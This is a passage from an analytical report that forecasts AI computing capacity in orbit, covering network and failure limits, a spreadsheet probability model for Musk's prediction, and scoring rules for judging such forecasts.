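With Starlink's lasers, training a frontier model in orbit makes no economic sense in either case. With the links Google proposes, the network might be good enough. Van Berkel notes that the usual method of averaging sends the data across the network once for each dimension, which would triple the exchange times in the cube. Even then, at 10 terabits and 16 million tokens, the exchange would take less time than the calculation. Before that correction, the flat grid, which Suncatcher uses in its example, is about 4.4 times slower than the cube.

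Van Berkel thinks even ten years looks optimistic for competitive training in orbit, and sees no obvious alternative to averaging the results at every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method is a possible alternative. Groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, which cuts the traffic between groups by a similar factor. It isn't clear how well this would work for a frontier model spread over thousands of satellites. Starcloud proposes to avoid the problem by attaching 40-megawatt modules to one large station and connecting them with cables, but Forethought points out that nobody has attempted this kind of assembly in space.

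Interruptions could be as serious as slow links. Forethought cites a Meta training cluster of 16,384 GPUs that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a satellite with 72 GPUs would have about one failure a month, while a job spanning 8,000 such satellites would have one about every five minutes. A ground cluster of the same size would have failures as often, but technicians could replace the failed parts.

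Radiation in orbit causes errors that computers on the ground mostly avoid, and estimates of how often they occur vary enormously. The earlier example explaining a 5% loss of time assumed one serious error per satellite per day. Across 8,000 satellites, that would be one every 11 seconds, too often for a training job in which every satellite has to wait for the others. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU per year, or one every 9 to 90 minutes for the whole job. The difference hardly matters for inference, because a satellite can reload the model after an error and only its own users notice.

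### From installed to usable capacity

Installed capacity already excludes failed chips and averages a satellite's power over its orbit. Usable capacity also takes account of interruptions, poor connections and time spent waiting for other machines. To express orbital capacity as the ground capacity that would do the same work:

usable capacity = installed capacity × (aₒ / a_g) × (lₒ / l_g) × n

Here a is the share of time without interruptions, and l is the share of time with an adequate connection to users. Subscripts on both indicate orbit or ground. The last factor, n, is the job's speed on the orbital network divided by its speed on the ground.

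For inference on single satellites, n is 1. In one example, Thummala and Falco assume that an orbital data centre has an adequate link 88% of the time and one on the ground has it 99% of the time. If the chips also run without interruption 95% of the time in orbit and 99% on the ground, a gigawatt in orbit is worth 0.85 gigawatts on the ground. The middle projection of half a gigawatt added in 2031 is then worth 0.43 gigawatts, or 0.48 if laser relays make the connection as reliable as on the ground.

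Training with 16 million tokens per batch depends on n but not on the connection to users. A gigawatt of satellites in the cube would be worth about 0.04 gigawatts with Starlink's lasers, 0.3 with links as fast as those in Google's test, and up to 0.96 with the proposed links. All three figures are generous because they count interruptions to only one satellite, though an interruption to any of the 8,000 could stop the job.

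Differences between chips can favour orbit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats peak processing speed as a strong proxy for inference, but inference capacity has recently grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If the whole difference came from newer chips, each H100e added during the year would do about 27% more of this work than the average H100e in the fleet. Satellites carrying only the newest chips could then do enough extra inference per H100e to offset their interruptions. But some of the gain may come from better software, which would also help older chips.

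### How large the market for orbit could be

If satellites can do only inference, their market can't exceed total demand for inference. If 60 to 85% of capacity is used for inference, the middle projection for 2031 implies 180 to 255 gigawatts of inference capacity, including 59 to 84 gigawatts added that year. Satellites would supply less than 1% of this new capacity in the middle projection for orbit, and 11 to 15% in the high projection of 9 gigawatts. In both cases, rockets and costs limit orbital computing much more than demand does.

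The cap matters more for Musk's prediction. The few hundred gigawatts a year he predicts would exceed all the capacity the world used for inference in the middle projection. If SpaceX launched every chip made for inference from 2027 onwards and all other chips stayed on the ground, inference would have to use more than 75% of capacity for the 2031 addition in orbit to exceed the total on the ground. At 60%, the addition would be about half the capacity on the ground.

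Satellites will also need available demand when they are ready. According to Forlini, Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, under contracts that start between 2026 and 2031 and in some cases last up to 20 years. These commitments include up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's own Nvidia GPUs through 2029. Developers can also move older training chips to inference when they buy new ones, so some of the growth in inference will need no new hardware. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic already has software that assigns work to several makers' chips in different clouds, so adding satellites for suitable jobs might not be very difficult.

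A forecaster estimating only how much hardware is installed can combine training and inference, since an idle training cluster counts as much as a busy one. The two need separate forecasts when the question is about useful output or revenue, or when orbital additions approach a tenth of new inference capacity, about 6 to 8 gigawatts a year in the middle projection for 2031. The training forecast should also have its own trigger for revision, such as a group of satellites sustaining 10 terabits per second on each link in orbit. Until that happens, the best forecast for training capacity in orbit is close to zero, apart from experiments that fit on one satellite.

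## Combining the estimates, giving probabilities and scoring them

If Musk's prediction means that the AI computing capacity added in orbit in one year will exceed all the capacity installed on the ground, it has about a 1% chance of coming true by the end of 2031. The ranges reached so far would alone give about one chance in 1,700, or 0.06%, and the rest of the 1% is an allowance for surprises.

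### A model that fits in one spreadsheet row

The model starts from two quantities, both in gigawatts of IT power. T is the power of all AI chips that enter service from 2027 to 2031, whether on Earth or in orbit. L is the power that rockets could add in orbit during 2031 if the supply of chips were unlimited.

| Quantity | Low (10% chance of less) | Middle | High (10% chance of more) |
|---|---|---|---|
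| T, all chips from 2027 to 2031 | 110 | 300 | 490 |
| L, orbital addition that rockets allow | 0.02 | 0.5 | 9 |

All six numbers are judgements. Each row of the spreadsheet is one possible future:

1. Draw two random numbers, one for T and one for L, with the formula NORM.S.INV(RAND()). Call each one z.
2. If z is positive, the quantity is middle × (high / middle)^(z / 1.28). If z is negative, it is middle × (middle / low)^(z / 1.28). This reproduces the table, because z exceeds 1.28 a tenth of the time.
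3. Estimate the chips made for 2031 alone as C = 99 × (T / 300)^1.5, which fits the three ground cases to within 5%.
4. Set the orbital addition O to L or C, whichever is smaller, because SpaceX can't launch chips that nobody has made.
5. Calculate the ratio as O / (T − 1.5 × O). The 1.5 removes the chips launched in 2031 and half as many again from earlier years, which is roughly what threefold yearly growth would leave in orbit.

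The median ratio is about 0.002, and the ratio falls between 0.00007 and 0.04 in 80% of the rows. It should exceed 1 in about 60 of 100,000 rows (0.06%). In those rows, the world makes at least 440 gigawatts of AI chips in five years, and SpaceX usually launches more than four-fifths of the final year's output.

Chip supply affects this result in two opposite ways. Dividing L by T, with no link between them, would give 0.4%. Subtracting the launched chips from the ground total raises that to 1.1%, and limiting launches to the chips available cuts it to 0.06%. An investment boom could also increase both chip production and rocket flights, and giving their random draws a correlation of 0.5 raises the result to 0.2%.

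The number of Starship flights affects the ratio most. Moving it from its low to its high value changes the ratio by a factor of 32, compared with 4.5 for total chip supply and 3 for specific power. Forethought is more optimistic about flights. Its "slow" scenario has 18 Starships each flying every six days in 2031, for a total of 1,095 launches and about 4 gigawatts. With 4 gigawatts as the middle value of L and the same relative spread, the model gives 0.6%. Forethought's fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts working in orbit by the end of 2030. That is more than the 73 gigawatts of AI chips entering service that year in the middle ground case, and Forethought thinks chips may be the limit by then.

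### The trouble with multiplying many steps

A more common approach is to list everything that has to go right, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. For Musk's prediction, the steps might be rocket reuse, lightweight satellites, enough chips, low cost, permits and customers. If each of these six steps has a 50% probability, the combined probability is 1.6%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a well-known use of this method. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, based on a chance of about 50% of passing each of six stages. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Each success was evidence that Silver had underestimated Trump's support, so the estimated chances of passing the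 later stages should have risen too.

The error can be large. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which each of the six steps has a 90% chance and one in which each has a 10% chance. Every step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%, but the chance that all six succeed is actually 27%. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely, and that lists often leave out other routes to the same result. For example, orbit could also pull ahead because governments had restricted data centres on the ground.

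Breaking a question into steps can be useful. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. The method works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but few people revise their views enough when they only imagine a success. The spreadsheet has fewer places to make this error because it has only two draws, although L still contains several hidden steps.

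### Surprises, and the probability for each reading

The ranges describe a world in which factories and rockets improve at rates people have seen before. Forethought likewise assumes no transformative AI. AI that designed chip tools, ran factories and built rockets could break both sets of estimates, and so could a discovery nobody has thought of. The simplest allowance is a second scenario with its own weight:

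probability = (1 − w) × m + w × q

Here w is the chance that manufacturing speeds up far beyond the ranges, m is the model's result, and q is the chance that the prediction comes true if that happens. The table sets w at 10%. For the main reading, q is only 10%, because faster factories would also add chips and power plants on the ground, and there would be little time left to launch most of the hardware.

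| Reading | Model (m) | If manufacturing speeds up (q) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital addition in 2031 exceeds ground stock at end of 2031 | 0.06% | 10% | 1% |
| The same, measured in H100e | 0.3% | 10% | 1% |
| The same, leaving out SpaceX's own ground sites (assumed to be a tenth of the total) | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| The same, for the year to February 2031 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Orbital stock exceeds ground stock at end of 2031 | 0.3% | 15% | 2% |
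| At least 300 GW enters service in orbit in 2031 | Under 0.01% | 20% | 2% |
| Orbital addition in 2031 exceeds the ground stock of February 2026 (up to 18 GW) | 5% | 50% | 10% |

The values of w and q are even less certain than the ranges, and they determine most of the combined figures. A reader who puts w at 30% would give the main reading a probability of about 3%.

The H100e row is higher because the chips launched in 2031 would all be new. AI 2027 splits growth in computing into yearly increases of 1.65-fold in chip production and 1.35-fold in chip efficiency. At that rate of efficiency growth, a watt of 2031 chips does about 1.4 times as much computing as an average watt in the five-year fleet. AI might speed up chip design before it speeds up factories, which would widen this gap without adding power capacity.

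### The path from 2027 to 2031

If annual additions in orbit rise from 0.1 gigawatts in 2028 to 300 in 2031, they must grow 3,000-fold in three years. At a constant rate, that is about 14.4-fold a year, with additions of 0.1, 1.4, 21 and 300 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI computing installed worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025, during a boom.

Bayes' rule gives an updated probability after each year's result. If a sign appears, the new probability is the old one times a / b, where a is the chance of seeing the sign if the prediction will come true and b is the chance of seeing it overall. If the sign doesn't appear, the new probability is the old one times (1 − a) / (1 − b). The values below are judgements for the main reading and start from a probability of 1%. Each row assumes that all the earlier signs appeared.

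| By the end of | What would have to be seen | b | a | Probability if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One full-sized AI satellite at its rated power, and at least 20 Starship flights in the year | 25% | 50% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 0.1 GW added during the year | 30% | 75% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2029 | 1.4 GW added during the year | 30% | 90% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 21 GW added during the year | 40% | 98% | 37% | 0.5% |

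If a sign is missing in 2027, the probability falls only slightly, because AI could still cause a jump in manufacturing later, but by 2030 it would be too late for such a jump. Even if all four signs appeared, the prediction would probably fail, because 300 gigawatts of chips is three times the amount made for 2031 in the middle ground case.

Musk's latest dates are roughly in line with the table. In November 2026 he was aiming to launch the first Nvidia-powered satellites in the third quarter of 2027 and to reach massive scale by 2029 (Liang, 2026, *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*). Satellite production is the thing to watch for 2028, because 0.1 gigawatts takes several hundred satellites. Gigasat, a planned plant of more than 11 million square feet in Bastrop, Texas, would make the solar panels (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of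 AI data center satellite*). If the plant isn't producing in volume by the end of 2028, the 2029 figure is probably out of reach.

At 40 kilowatts per ton, launching 1.4 gigawatts would take about 360 Starship flights, and launching 21 gigawatts would take about 5,200. Forethought reported in May 2026 that US site approvals limited Starship to 145 launches a year, so regulators would have to raise that limit before 2029.

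Progress on the ground is evidence too. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX has raised its estimate for ground capacity in 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, with 3.6 already under construction. If SpaceX reaches that figure, orbital capacity will have a larger total to exceed, which should lower the probability even if the first satellites work perfectly.

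### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they state what they really believe. The two most common proper rules for a yes-or-no question are

Brier score = (p − y)²

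logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

where p is the probability of "Yes", and y is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Someone who believes there is a 5% chance expects a Brier score of 0.0475 for saying 5%, 0.05 for saying 0% and 0.07 for saying 20%. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Suppose a bold forecaster gives the main reading 60%, a cautious one gives it 1%, and a third calls it impossible.

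| Forecast | Brier, if "No" | Logarithmic, if "No" | Brier, if "Yes" | Logarithmic, if "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Cautious, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| Impossible, 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

If the answer is "No", the cautious forecaster does much better on both scores. The Brier score is almost the same for forecasts of 1% and 0%, whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. This makes the logarithmic score more suitable for rare events, but a single careless 0% can ruin a forecaster's whole record if the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so contest organisers should choose the rule before anyone makes a forecast.

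A single question that resolves "No" can't show whether 1% was a better forecast than 5%. The yearly thresholds for orbital capacity, from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, give 20 questions, which together are a much better test. Their answers aren't independent, however, because a delay to Starship would affect nearly all of them.

### Scoring quantities

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a forecast that covers a range of possible outcomes. It adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the quantity could pass, so a forecast scores better when it is close to the actual outcome and suitably narrow.

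The choice of scale can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose orbital capacity grows by 100 gigawatts in 2031, after one forecaster predicted 0.5 and another predicted 300. The absolute errors are 99.5 and 200 gigawatts, so the first forecaster scores better, despite being too low by a factor of 200 when the second was too high by a factor of only 3. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome before scoring reverses the ranking. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for epidemics, which also grow exponentially, and shows that the score remains proper.

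Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules*, give a formula for a bell-shaped forecast that works in a spreadsheet:

CRPS = s × [v × (2Φ(v) − 1) + 2φ(v) − 1/√π], with v = (log₁₀ y − log₁₀ m) / s

Here y is the outcome, m is the forecaster's median, and s is the standard deviation in powers of ten. Φ(v) is NORM.S.DIST(v, TRUE) and φ(v) is NORM.S.DIST(v, FALSE). In the table, the cautious forecaster has a median of 0.5 gigawatts and an s of 1, close to the orbital range used above. The bold forecaster has a median of 300 gigawatts and an s of 0.4, which puts 80% of the probability between about 90 and 980 gigawatts.

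| Forecast | Outcome 0.5 GW | Outcome 5 GW | Outcome 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, median 0.5 GW | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| Bold, median 300 GW | 2.55 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| The single number 300 GW | 2.78 | 1.78 | 0.48 |

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a year with no launches would make the score impossible to calculate. To prevent this, the rules also need a small floor, such as adding 1 megawatt to every forecast and outcome.

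### Predictions without a probability, and predictions that come true late

The last row of the table shows how to score a single number. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) points out that the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the outcome, so Musk's figure can be compared directly with forecasts that include a range. It does slightly worse than the bold range in all three cases because it makes no allowance for error, and it would win only if the outcome were very close to 300.

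In his comparison with the ground, Musk said "probably", which must mean more than 50%. If the answer is "No", any such probability gets a worse Brier score than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The exact score depends on the number assigned to "probably", so publishing the scores for 55% and 90% (0.30 and 0.81) is fairer than choosing one number for him.

Forecasters asked for a single number should also know whether to give a median or an average. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the median is the right choice when forecasts are scored by absolute error, and the average when they are scored by squared error. In the spreadsheet, the median orbital addition is 0.5 gigawatts, but the average is about 4 because a few very large outcomes raise it. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of about eight.

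A prediction that comes true late was wrong about its date, so the original question should stay "No". One way to give partial credit is to score the forecast growth rate. Bosse and colleagues show that the error in natural logarithms, divided by the number of years, is the error in the average growth rate. Suppose additions in orbit are 0.1 gigawatts in 2028 and 5 gigawatts in 2031. Additions would have grown 3.7-fold a year, while a forecast of 300 gigawatts for 2031 implied 14.4-fold. The forecaster would have been right to expect very fast growth, but the yearly multiple they forecast would be almost four times the actual one.

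The other measure is time. If a year's orbital additions first exceed the ground total in 2036, it will have taken ten years instead of the five Musk forecast. A sceptic who said in 2026 that it would happen in 2045 would have missed by nine years, compared with Musk's five. As ratios the errors are almost equal, since Musk's time was too short by a factor of 2 and the sceptic's too long by a factor of 1.9. The judges should choose their measure in advance. A forecast that is right only about direction deserves little credit, because the orbital total in 2026 was fewer than ten H100e and was almost certain to rise.

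Judges should score all of a forecaster's predictions, including forgotten ones. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always predicted far too high. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Judging Musk only by Starlink, or the sceptics only by Teledesic, is the same mistake as scoring only those extreme outcomes.
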